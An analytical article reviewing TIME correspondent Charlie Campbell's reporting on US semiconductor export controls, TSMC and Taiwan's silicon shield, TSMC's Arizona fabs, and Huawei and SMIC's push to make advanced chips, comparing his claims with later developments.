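# Charlie Campbell's TIME reporting on US chip export controls and Chinese semiconductors

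## Who Charlie Campbell is and what the chip controls restrict

Charlie Campbell is a journalist at the American magazine TIME who writes about business, technology and geopolitics in Asia. He has written repeatedly about the contest between the United States and China over advanced computer chips. These stories centre on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, and the American chip designer Nvidia. The US government competes largely through export controls, which forbid companies to sell listed goods, software or services to certain countries or firms, or require a licence for the sale.

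Campbell joined TIME in 2013, according to his World Economic Forum biography. He was a reporter and then an associate editor in Hong Kong, moved to Beijing as a correspondent, and later ran the magazine's coverage of the region from Shanghai. Most biographies call him China bureau chief in that last post, but the one at the World Media Group, an alliance of publishers, calls him East Asia bureau chief. By 2023 he was a correspondent in Singapore, according to the Milken Institute, a think tank that hosts conferences. The institute's 2024 biography calls him a senior correspondent. None of these biographies confirms a later title, such as editor at large. He still writes about chips for TIME. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026), published on 23 November, covers Taiwan's hope that its chips and drones can deter Beijing.

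Campbell is a generalist. His biography for the Bay of Bengal Conversation, a conference in Bangladesh, lists reporting on North Korea and Myanmar's democratic transition, cover stories on the Christchurch mosque shootings and the COVID-19 pandemic, and interviews with the leaders of South Korea, Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines. He usually writes long reported features, for which he visits the place and interviews the person in charge. For a 2021 TIME profile of TSMC, he toured the company's headquarters and had an exclusive interview with its chairman, Mark Liu. He also has a byline on *The Architects of AI*, TIME's 2025 Person of the Year feature. According to CBS News, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Baidu's Robin Li all spoke to TIME for that story.

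### From design to finished chip

A chip is a sliver of silicon that carries billions of switches called transistors. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors built to train and run AI models, and almost no company makes them alone.

Chipmaking begins with design, which American firms lead. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Apple or Qualcomm decide what a chip should do and lay out its circuits, using software that comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens EDA, a German-American business. Most of these firms own no factories and send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Morris Chang founded TSMC on that model in 1987, when chipmakers normally designed and manufactured their own chips. Georgetown professor Charles Wessner told Fortune (2024) that most people, including those in Taiwan,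 did not believe it would work. But new factories, or fabs, became so expensive that one chip designer after another gave up manufacturing, and TSMC now dominates production of the most advanced chips.

Inside the fab, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that yields many chips. The critical machine is the lithography machine, which uses light to print the pattern of each layer. Older models use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which prints finer patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. They cost around $175 million each when Campbell visited TSMC, and he reported that a large fab has 20. Other specialists supply the rest of the line. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make processing equipment, and the American firm KLA makes inspection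 equipment.

Foundries improve this process in generations called nodes. The industry names each node in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process with more tightly packed transistors. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. In 2021 the most advanced node in commercial production was 5 nm, which only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung could produce. Campbell reported that the coming 3 nm chips should run up to 15% faster and use far less power.

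Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, matters as much as the node. Campbell calculates that if a chip takes around 1,500 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 22% of chips survive them all (0.999 to the power of 1,500). For a 90% yield, each step would need to succeed about 99.993% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since it assumes that any failed step ruins the chip, but it explains why buying the machines does not make a company a competitive chipmaker. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so a foundry with a 20% yield pays four and a half times as much per working chip as one with a 90% yield.

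The last step is packaging. For ordinary chips this means testing and assembly, much of it done in Southeast Asia. AI chips need more elaborate packaging because their processors can calculate faster than normal memory can supply data. They use high-bandwidth memory, a vertical stack of eight to twelve memory layers with thousands of connections running through them, which sits in the same package as the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the increase in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second to 3.35 terabytes. In 2023, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung held 53% and 38% of the market for this memory, and the American firm Micron held the rest. TSMC does much of the work of joining memory and processor for Nvidia.

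China is mostly at the end of this chain, where its factories put chips into phones, computers and cars. It imported around $350 billion worth of chips in 2020, according to Campbell's profile.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The firms that dominate the difficult steps of chipmaking are in the United States and four places friendly to it: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Biden administration decided to use that dominance to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said that the United States had to secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI that multiply a country's strength. The first general export rule followed in October.

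The controls restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. They also restricted sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs that produced processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, and of components that Chinese firms might use to build their own tools. They barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. This last restriction hurt the fabs because chipmaking machines need specialists to install and service them, and many of those specialists were American.

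The rule required a licence for an AI chip only if it crossed two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the threshold. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes a second. Large AI models train on thousands of chips at once, so a slow connection was supposed to make a fast chip much less useful. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips, left their processors largely unchanged, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800.

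The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test. A chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, and a chip scoring as low as 1,600 could need one if its performance density (its score divided by the area of its silicon) was high. Without the density test, a designer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones, each below the threshold, and connected them in the data centre. CSIS traces the change to a mistake in the original rule, which underestimated how far a developer can get with large quantities of weaker chips. The new rule also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to keep Chinese buyers from ordering through a third country. After American lobbying, the Netherlands agreed to restrict its most advanced DUV machines as well.

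In December 2024, the United States banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation onward, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. This may have been the best-targeted measure of the three years, because three companies make nearly all such memory and an AI chip without it spends much of its time waiting for data.

The same package widened the controls on tools. Until then, an American toolmaker could legally supply an advanced Chinese fab from a factory abroad, as long as no US person took part. The new rule extended US authority to foreign-made equipment that depended on US technology, in some cases because of a single chip inside it. It also covered tools used for both old and new nodes, because Chinese engineers were using them to push DUV machines past their intended limits. The Commerce Department added 140 companies to its Entity List of foreign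 organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to.

One provision addressed evasion at SMIC, where an overhead track carried wafers between an advanced fab, which the rules covered, and an older one next to it, which they largely did not. Suppliers now had to check whether a customer's building was physically connected to an advanced fab. They also had to take more care over where their goods ended up, after investigators found smuggling operations with single orders worth more than $100 million.

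### The case against the controls

Opponents argue that the controls speed up the development of the industry they are meant to hold back. Huang is the best known of them, and he has billions of dollars in sales at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the controls a "failure" in May 2025, and that China had put even more money into its technology industry since they began. A year later, Huang said in an interview covered by eWeek (2026) that the controls had pushed Chinese AI companies toward domestic suppliers, especially Huawei.

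The usual reply is that China's chip output is still too small. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Both sides could be right, because controls can make China's chip industry grow faster and still leave it far too small to supply the country's AI companies. The gap matters most for Sullivan's purpose, so a single impressive Chinese chip does not prove that the policy failed.

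It is harder to tell how much of the growth would have happened without the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. Campbell's TSMC profile, published in 2021, a year before the first general rule, already described billions in Chinese spending with poor results, including the collapse of at least six multibillion-dollar chip firms in two years. China's ambition therefore predates the controls, but the controls gave Chinese AI companies that would have bought from Nvidia a reason to buy Chinese chips, and a struggling industry needs buyers at least as much as subsidies. Even 2021 is an imperfect baseline, because Washington had by then cut Huawei off from TSMC and was blocking Chinese purchases of equipment.

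### Campbell's claims and his interviewees' claims

In features built on interviews with powerful people, the interviewees' views make up much of the text, and a careless reader can easily take them for Campbell's. Huang wants to sell chips to China. Liu ran a company whose most advanced factories were in Taiwan, and whose customers were under political pressure to have it build in America.

The TSMC profile shows how to tell the views Campbell reports from his own. When Liu says that "semiconductor localization will not increase supply-chain resilience", that is Liu's opinion, and Campbell is responsible only for reporting it accurately. Some paragraphs later, Campbell makes the judgement his own by writing, without attribution, of "a localization craze driven by politics rather than by science or business". If the American factories turn out well, that counts against both Campbell and Liu.

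Elsewhere in the same article, Campbell doesn't take a side on whether the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from invasion. He writes that "strategists say" it does, then quotes Oriana Skylar Mastro, a Stanford specialist on China's military, who thinks the value of those chips may make Taiwan more vulnerable. He also gives Liu's answer that the threat is "overblown". It would be wrong to attribute any of these positions to Campbell. The same applies to paraphrase, since a sentence that begins "Liu suggests" gives Liu's view. Headlines are even weaker evidence of Campbell's views because editors write them at most magazines.

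## Taiwan and TSMC between Washington and Beijing

When Campbell profiled TSMC for TIME in 2021, a year before the first general export rule, the company was worth $550 billion. It made more than half of the world's made-to-order chips and, by some estimates, over 90% of the most advanced ones. Campbell traces that lead partly to Morris Chang, who sold chips at a loss in the early years to win market share, and partly to Apple. After a legal fight with its supplier Samsung, Apple moved its orders to TSMC and wanted a new node for every iPhone. TSMC began making small improvements every year instead of a large one every two years or so, as was normal for chipmakers, and this gave its engineers more practice with each new technique.

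By 2021 this lead worried Washington. A worldwide chip shortage was going to cut car deliveries by 3.9 million from the year before, and the Pentagon did not want its missiles and fighter jets to depend on an island that Beijing threatens to invade. TSMC had agreed in 2020 to build a $12 billion fab in Arizona. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told Campbell that the reason was "political nudges on our customers". American firms accounted for 65% of TSMC's sales. Liu thought moving factories to the United States might even "degrade resilience", and suggested that America put the money into system design, AI and quantum computing instead.

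### The yield argument against moving

Liu gives little reasoning for that view in the article, so Campbell supplies most of it, starting with yield. At the 99.9% success rate per step in his example, about 22% of chips survive. At 99.99%, about 86% would survive. That improvement would almost quadruple the number of working chips from the same wafers, but each step has 100 to 500 variables to control.

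The same calculation shows why a foundry might dread opening a new site. If each step succeeded 99.99% of the time at a fab in Taiwan and 99.98% at its copy in Arizona, an engineer checking any one step would hardly notice the difference, but the yield would fall from 86% to 74%. Peter Hanbury, a chip specialist at the consultancy Bain, asked whether the water, air or chemicals in Arizona might differ slightly, and pointed out that TSMC's researchers would no longer be a bullet train ride away. But yields improve as engineers find the faults, so the calculation gives reason to expect a slow and expensive start in Arizona, but not a plant that stays worse than one in Taiwan.

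Campbell also argued that moving a fab would do little to strengthen the supply chain, because a fab covers only one stage of a chain that runs through several countries. He expected the Arizona plant to make 5 nm chips that would be "a couple of nodes behind the fastest" when mass production began in 2024. He concluded from both points that politics was driving localisation.

### What Lai said and what TIME printed

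In June 2024 Campbell published Lai Ching-te's first interview as president of Taiwan, *Taiwan's New President Lai Ching-te Is Standing His Ground* (Campbell, 2024). On the same day Taiwan's Presidential Office released a transcript of the conversation, *President Lai interviewed by Time magazine* (2024), so readers can check the article against it.

Campbell told Lai that Taiwan makes 90% of the most advanced chips, but that US export restrictions stop those chips from going to China. He added that Taiwanese investment in China is plummeting and that TSMC is receiving billions under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories. He then asked whether Lai feared that Taiwan's industry was raising the risk of conflict by moving closer to the United States and "being kept apart from China".

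Lai began by describing the industry, which depends on equipment, components and technology from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. He then promised that his government would respect TSMC's decisions to expand abroad if they suited its business. Finally, he argued that supply chains were being reorganised in many countries, so he did not believe this would increase the risk of conflict. He did not mention the export restrictions, which were half of the question.

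The article includes Lai's remark that semiconductors have become crucial and his conclusion about the risk, but omits his reason for that conclusion and his promise to TSMC. It also moves his reassurance to follow a passage on China's new fighter jets, warships and missiles, and on an American admiral's testimony that Beijing wanted to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027. Campbell introduces the reassurance with "Lai, once again, projects calm". A reader would assume that Lai was responding to the military build-up, but he was talking about where companies put their factories.

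Some of the changes are improvements. Campbell's question implied that the controls kept all of Taiwan's most advanced chips out of China, while the article says, more accurately, that they bar TSMC's clients Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese firms. He also added the size of the subsidies, $39 billion in total and $6.6 billion for TSMC. But he states as fact that China's share of Taiwan's foreign investment fell from 83.8% in 2010 to 11.4% in 2023, although the transcript shows he got those figures from Lai. The largest addition is a paragraph on the silicon shield, a phrase neither man used in the interview.

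### Do the controls weaken the silicon shield?

The shield argument is that China's factories need Taiwan's chips and a war would stop the supply, so Beijing has a reason not to start one. Campbell cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost the world $10 trillion, about a tenth of its annual output. But if Washington already keeps some of those chips from China in peacetime, Beijing has less to lose by fighting. On this point, Campbell writes only that if the controls risk weakening the shield, President Biden has offered "a genuine one" in the form of weapons. The article does not examine whether the controls do carry that risk.

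US export controls have only partly cut China off from TSMC's chips. The rules apply mainly to AI chips above a set performance, to high-bandwidth memory, and to buyers on the Entity List such as Huawei, which TSMC stopped supplying in 2020. An ordinary phone, laptop or car processor falls far below the AI thresholds, even if TSMC makes it on its most advanced process, and Chinese factories can still buy it unless they or their customers are on the list. Such chips make up most of what those factories install. Lai told Campbell that China still accounted for 35.5% of Taiwan's foreign trade in 2023, the first full year of the controls. That figure covers all goods, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has little left to lose.

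AI chips are a worrying exception. If TSMC's fabs stopped, American AI companies would lose most of their supply, while Chinese companies would lose chips they were mostly not allowed to buy anyway. A planner in Beijing who thought AI would decide the contest with the United States could see an advantage in that, but would have to weigh it against the collapse of China's electronics exports. So the controls probably weaken the shield without removing it.

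In a second version of the shield, the chips protect Taiwan because America needs them. The Economist's *Why Trump's MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan* describes them as a guarantee that America and its allies will protect the island. Lin Hong-wen, a Taiwanese journalist who has covered the industry since 1993, gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*. He says that foreign media invented the term, but that most Taiwanese share the feeling behind it and call TSMC a "nation-guarding sacred mountain". Export controls on China do not weaken this version of the shield, but factories in Arizona might, because they would reduce America's need for the island.

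Oriana Skylar Mastro, the Stanford specialist whom Campbell quoted in 2021, argued the opposite. If Beijing controlled the world's chip supply, she said, it could dictate the terms of peace, so the chips give it a reason to take Taiwan. Lai's description of the industry suggests an objection. A captured fab would need Dutch machines, Japanese materials and American parts, and those governments would cut them off. Taiwan's fabs would then be much less useful to China as a source of chips. This does less to weaken Mastro's point about bargaining, since Beijing could still offer to let production resume, and every country short of chips would have a reason to accept.

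Liu replied that the threat of invasion is "overblown", which does not answer her argument about what China would gain from taking the island. He thought China was unlikely to try because Taiwan would not provoke a war and because the outcome depended on relations between Washington and Beijing. The second reason is hardly reassuring, because those relations got worse. China has not invaded since, but this is weak evidence for Liu or for the shield, as Beijing may have held back for many other reasons.

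The silicon shield that Campbell called "genuine" looks less solid now than in 2024. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, pressed Taiwan to move half of its chip production to the United States. Lomberg (2025), in *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?*, summed up the message as a demand to move quickly or risk losing American military protection. In May 2026 Campbell's colleague Richard Hall reported that Trump had left US support for Taiwan uncertain after a visit to Beijing. Campbell's 2024 article quoted Kerry Brown of King's College London saying that the era of America as a predictable partner was over. Brown's assessment has held up better than Campbell's own remark about Biden's weapons.

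TIME's *Taiwan* page lists three more pieces by Campbell up to July 2026: one on a constitutional court hearing, one on the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and *Taiwan in the Shadow of War*, from October 2025. None has a headline about chips or tariffs. He returned to the subject in a November 2026 feature on Taiwan's "security shield".

### Arizona after five years

The first Arizona fab started on time and has produced chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a refined version of the 5 nm process Campbell expected. TSMC was then making 3 nm chips in Taiwan, so Arizona began one node behind rather than the couple he had predicted. The gap soon widened. TSMC planned to begin 2 nm production in Taiwan in 2025, and by June 2026 it was expanding that process at several fabs, according to *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026).

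His worry about quality has not come true. The first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city is promoting its largest investor, so its claim needs other support. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the fab is contributing to profits, and AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives that figure for Apple alone. A fab with serious yield problems would struggle to contribute to profits or supply that many chips.

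But Liu was right about the cost. Lin told ChinaTalk that costs in the United States are several times those in Taiwan. TSMC doubles the salaries of the employees it sends to Arizona, he said, and they still earn less than their American colleagues. Customers are evidently willing to pay enough to make the plant worthwhile, with help from the subsidies.

The next fabs have been slower. TSMC (2022) planned to start 3 nm production at the second fab in 2026. It later delayed the start to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because of demand from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was complete in 2025, but production cannot begin until TSMC has installed the equipment, the line produces working chips consistently, and each customer has then approved its own designs on that line, according to GeekRadar's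 *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). A third fab, for 2 nm chips and a later process called A16, should reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC had begun preparing the site of a fourth by July 2026.

Work on the fifth began on 4 December 2026, at a ceremony that caused confusion about the size of the investment. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. According to *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Reuters, 2026), the company then said that Wei had been referring to money announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion. That is 22 times the $12 billion that Campbell reported in 2021, and it is meant to pay for 12 facilities, including packaging plants.

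Campbell's point about the rest of the supply chain still applies to packaging. TSMC did not begin early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona until 2026, so for now it can make the silicon for an AI chip in the state but cannot finish the chip there.

### Tariffs, investment and the question of politics

Campbell's central claim in 2021 was that politics, rather than science or business, drove localisation. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, rejects that claim. In NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan*, he attributed the company's expansion beyond Taiwan to customer demand and pointed out that 70% of TSMC's revenue comes from the United States. He also said Taiwan is a small island with limited land, water and power.

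Washington has worked hard to shape that demand, which weakens Huang's explanation. A January 2026 trade deal provides for $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring more of the supply chain to America. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's latest commitment as a result of the deal. In September Lutnick expected Taiwan to add $20 billion to $30 billion, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

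Tariffs are the other source of pressure, though so far they have been more a threat than a cost. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The duty exempts chips for American data centres. As a result, Hsiao (2026) found in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country almost untouched by the duty in the first half of the year. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it had still not appeared in late August.

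Taiwan wants its own exemptions in place before the United States imposes a wider chip tariff. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun told reporters in June that the two sides should first agree on tariff-free quotas for Taiwanese companies that invest in America, and said of the wider tariff, "the later the better", as Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA, 2026) reported. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary confirmed he was planning such a tariff, with an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. Separate American tariffs on countries accused of overproduction exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them, according to Ahn Young-kook (2026) of South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

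A company that can avoid a tariff by building in Arizona has a business reason to build there, but politicians created that reason. Campbell was therefore right that the push came from politicians, but wrong to treat politics and business as alternatives. He could hardly have foreseen how much the AI boom would increase American orders.

The effect on the silicon shield will take years to show. Taiwan used to require TSMC to keep its most advanced production at home, but The Economist reports that it has relaxed the rule. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. It puts Taiwan's current share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90%. Taiwanese officials have called moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity "impossible". TSMC's plans would put around 30% of its capacity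 at 2 nm and beyond in Arizona, but only once every announced fab is complete, and the fifth has no production date. The second fab is due to start in 2027, the year the American admiral's warning was about.

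## Huawei, SMIC and China's effort to make its own advanced chips

Campbell also assessed TSMC's main Chinese rival, the Shanghai foundry SMIC, in his 2021 TIME profile of TSMC. He wrote that despite $300 million in government grants in 2019, SMIC's best chip was "about five years behind TSMC's, with little hope of catching up". His examples of wasted Chinese money included Wuhan Hongxin, a $20 billion chip venture that turned out to be a scam run by people with no experience in the industry. The fraud shows how carelessly local officials backed chip projects, but it is weak evidence about SMIC, which had working fabs and paying customers.

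The five-year estimate was reasonable. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in volume in late 2019, about four years after TSMC began making its comparable 16 nm chips. By 2021 TSMC had moved on to 5 nm.

In the same article, Campbell wrote that TSMC no longer supplied Huawei, which American intelligence agencies had called a proxy for Beijing "without presenting hard evidence". He had examined that accusation at length two years earlier.

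### The 2019 feature and the loss of TSMC

*Inside the Controversial Company Helping China Control the Future of the Internet* (Campbell, 2019) appeared on 23 May 2019, eight days after the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List. Campbell interviewed Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, in Shenzhen. He spoke to the American intelligence official Sue Gordon and to a Montana wheat farmer whose phone signal depended on a Huawei tower. The article is mainly about 5G networks, where Campbell thought the United States was losing to China. On chips, he reported that American companies had sold Huawei about $10 billion of components the year before. He called the listing "devastating", but added that Huawei had long been developing its own chips and an alternative to Google's Android.

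Campbell reported that the United States had been unable to prove that Huawei built back doors (hidden ways into its equipment). A British oversight board had found serious flaws in Huawei's software but no sign that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would rather go to prison than install a back door. Even without proof of past spying, Campbell concluded that there was "good reason to be wary", because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to help state intelligence and Huawei could hardly refuse.

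His shorter remark in 2021 is fair about the spying claims but leaves out the formal grounds for the listing. The Commerce Department had cited criminal charges that Huawei violated American sanctions on Iran, and prosecutors did have hard evidence for that accusation, which was separate from the spying claims. In September 2021 Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, admitted in a deal with US prosecutors that she had misled a bank about the company's business in Iran.

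The 2019 listing mainly restricted American suppliers, so Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could still send its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. Every advanced foundry uses such tools, so TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei that September. In December the department added SMIC to the Entity List as well.

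Huawei could then buy phone processors from the American firm Qualcomm only under licence, and Qualcomm had to modify them so they did not work with 5G, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. tech played a role in building Huawei's Kirin 9000s AP*. In an undated entry on Huawei for TIME, Campbell wrote that the American campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment had "done little to slow its ascent". That may have been true of network equipment, but losing TSMC did far more damage to Huawei's phones.

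### How SMIC made a 7 nm chip without EUV

Huawei quietly released a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, as Hogan (2023) recounts in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took one apart. The phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, was a 7 nm chip with a built-in 5G modem, designed by HiSilicon and manufactured by SMIC.

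SMIC had no EUV machines. The best DUV machines print with light of 193 nm wavelength, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. Even with a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image, a DUV machine cannot print parallel lines much closer than 80 nm apart in one exposure, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The densest wiring on a 7 nm chip needs about 40 nm. Engineers get around this limit by printing one layer in several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. In its simplest form it has four steps:

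1. Engineers divide the pattern between two masks, the stencils through which the machine projects light. Each mask carries every second line, so its lines are 80 nm apart.
2. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, project the first mask, and etch those lines into a protective layer.
3. They coat the wafer again and project the second mask, so that its lines fall halfway between the first ones.
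4. They etch the combined pattern, with lines 40 nm apart, into the chip.

The third step is the hardest. If the lines are 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps become 16 nm and 24 nm, and wires that are too close together can short-circuit.

A second method avoids some of this risk. Engineers deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two finer lines. Repeating the process gives four. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so there is less to align. However, the method produces only regular stripes, and cutting them into useful circuits takes further exposures.

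The Edge Singapore wrote that the Kirin 9000s was "not a technological revelation", because SMIC had access to the technologies that TSMC first used for 7 nm. Huawei had already sold phones with 7 nm chips in 2018, when TSMC still made its chips.

Extra exposures raise costs because each one requires more coating, etching and measuring, and takes up time on a machine that SMIC may be unable to replace. They also lower the yield, since every added step can ruin the chip. Adding 300 steps to the 1,500 in Campbell's example, at the same 99.9% success rate per step, would cut the yield from 22% to 17%.

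The cost of the exposures alone is bearable. *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences*, in The Strategist, estimated that making 5 nm chips with DUV could raise lithography costs by about 60%. Lithography is around a third of a chip's total cost, so the chip would cost about 20% more. Poor yield can raise the cost much further. If SMIC paid 20% more per wafer and got half as many working chips from it, each working chip would cost 2.4 times as much.

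A normal foundry would lose its customers at such prices. But Huawei could not go to TSMC, and Harjani notes in *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative* that restrictions change the cost calculation.

### What the Mate 60 Pro proved

Critics saw the phone as proof that the export controls had failed. The October 2022 rule was supposed to keep Chinese fabs from making advanced chips, but a phone with a Chinese-made one went on sale less than a year later. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* argued that, at worst, the chip showed that China could find gaps in the controls, but that the controls still seemed to limit how many cutting-edge chips it could make.

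Raimondo's response changed. In September 2023 she said there was "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Two weeks later she told a Senate committee that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). In an April 2024 television interview she argued that the controls were working, because the chip was years behind American ones.

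She was right about the quality, as Apple released an iPhone with a 3 nm chip from TSMC only weeks after the Mate 60 Pro. Her doubts about scale looked weaker by April 2024, when TechInsights found a newer chip from SMIC's improved 7 nm process in Huawei's next flagship, the Pura 70. Fortune (2024) reported that this cast doubt on the idea that the first phone was a one-off.

Neither side could learn much about the effect of the October 2022 rule from this chip, because SMIC had obtained the American technology it used before the rule existed. That technology came from Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to PhoneArena's account of a Bloomberg report. The earlier ban on EUV machines, which Washington and its allies imposed, explains much better why SMIC was at 7 nm while TSMC was at 3 nm.

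Campbell covered the phone briefly in *Huawei* (2024), an entry in TIME's list of the 100 most influential companies, published on 30 May. He reported that Huawei had restructured its supply chains and more than doubled its annual profit to $12 billion. He wrote that the phone's "homemade 7-nanometer chip" had astonished the industry and alarmed American policymakers. He quoted a speech by Meng but no chip specialist, and concluded that further sanctions would not intimidate Huawei.

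His conclusion has held up, but "homemade" is misleading because SMIC made the chip in China on foreign machines. Fortune (2024) had reported almost three months earlier that China still could not entirely replace certain foreign components and equipment. The controls exploit this dependence, since the machines need spare parts and servicing and a growing fab needs more machines.

### From phone chips to AI chips

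A foundry that can make a phone processor may still struggle with an AI chip. The Kirin 9000s covers about 1 square centimetre of silicon, while the processor die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) in Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is about six times that size. If random defects leave 80% of the small dies intact, only about 26% of dies six times the size will be free of defects (0.8 to the power of 6). Designers reduce the loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the chip with the remaining sections working, but an immature process always lowers the yield of large dies more than that of small ones.

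Huawei aimed to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, but each 910C contains two, so the number of finished chips would be considerably lower. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2024 the United States barred China from buying it.

The 910C reaches up to 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 on certain tasks, according to thegeek.games' *TIME100*, a news item on Huawei's place in TIME's 2025 company list. That is respectable for a 7 nm chip, but its relative performance could be much lower on other tasks. Nvidia has also since replaced the H100, which dates from 2022, with faster chips. In April 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model adapted to Huawei's chips, and He Hui of the consultancy Omdia told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that the Ascend series was China's "best homegrown alternative to Nvidia".

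Buyers can make up for weak chips by using more of them, so ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* multiplies chip quality by quantity to get total computing power. It notes that TSMC no longer makes Chinese AI chips, so Huawei depends on what SMIC and other Chinese fabs can produce. This dependence is the main reason to doubt that Huawei can match Nvidia soon. CFR accounts for both quality and quantity in its estimate that Huawei's output is a small and shrinking fraction of Nvidia's.

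Campbell was more optimistic about China's progress in TIME's 2025 Person of the Year feature, which he wrote with Andrew R. Chow and Billy Perrigo. They wrote that a Communist Party push was "closing" the gap between Chinese and foreign semiconductors, citing as evidence that Huawei's chips had outperformed the best ones Nvidia could legally sell to China. *Backfire* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the controls, also cites reports that Huawei can replace Nvidia's H20.

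But Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20, a chip made for China, to comply with American rules, so Huawei could beat it without getting closer to Nvidia's best products. The article reported that the chips Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell to China were more powerful than anything Huawei offered, though weaker than those on sale in America. Baidu's Robin Li gave a more cautious assessment than the article's, telling TIME that China was "probably a few years behind on chips".

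### Has the five-year gap closed?

SMIC says little about its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by taking apart Huawei's products. In December 2025 TechInsights found that the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max was made with a new SMIC process, N+3. N+3 packs transistors more tightly than SMIC's 7 nm process but less tightly than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The Strategist's 2023 prediction that China could make 5 nm chips with DUV by 2025 or 2026 was nearly right.

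| Process | TSMC volume production | SMIC equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023, in the Mate 60 Pro | about 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, but less dense | more than 5 years |

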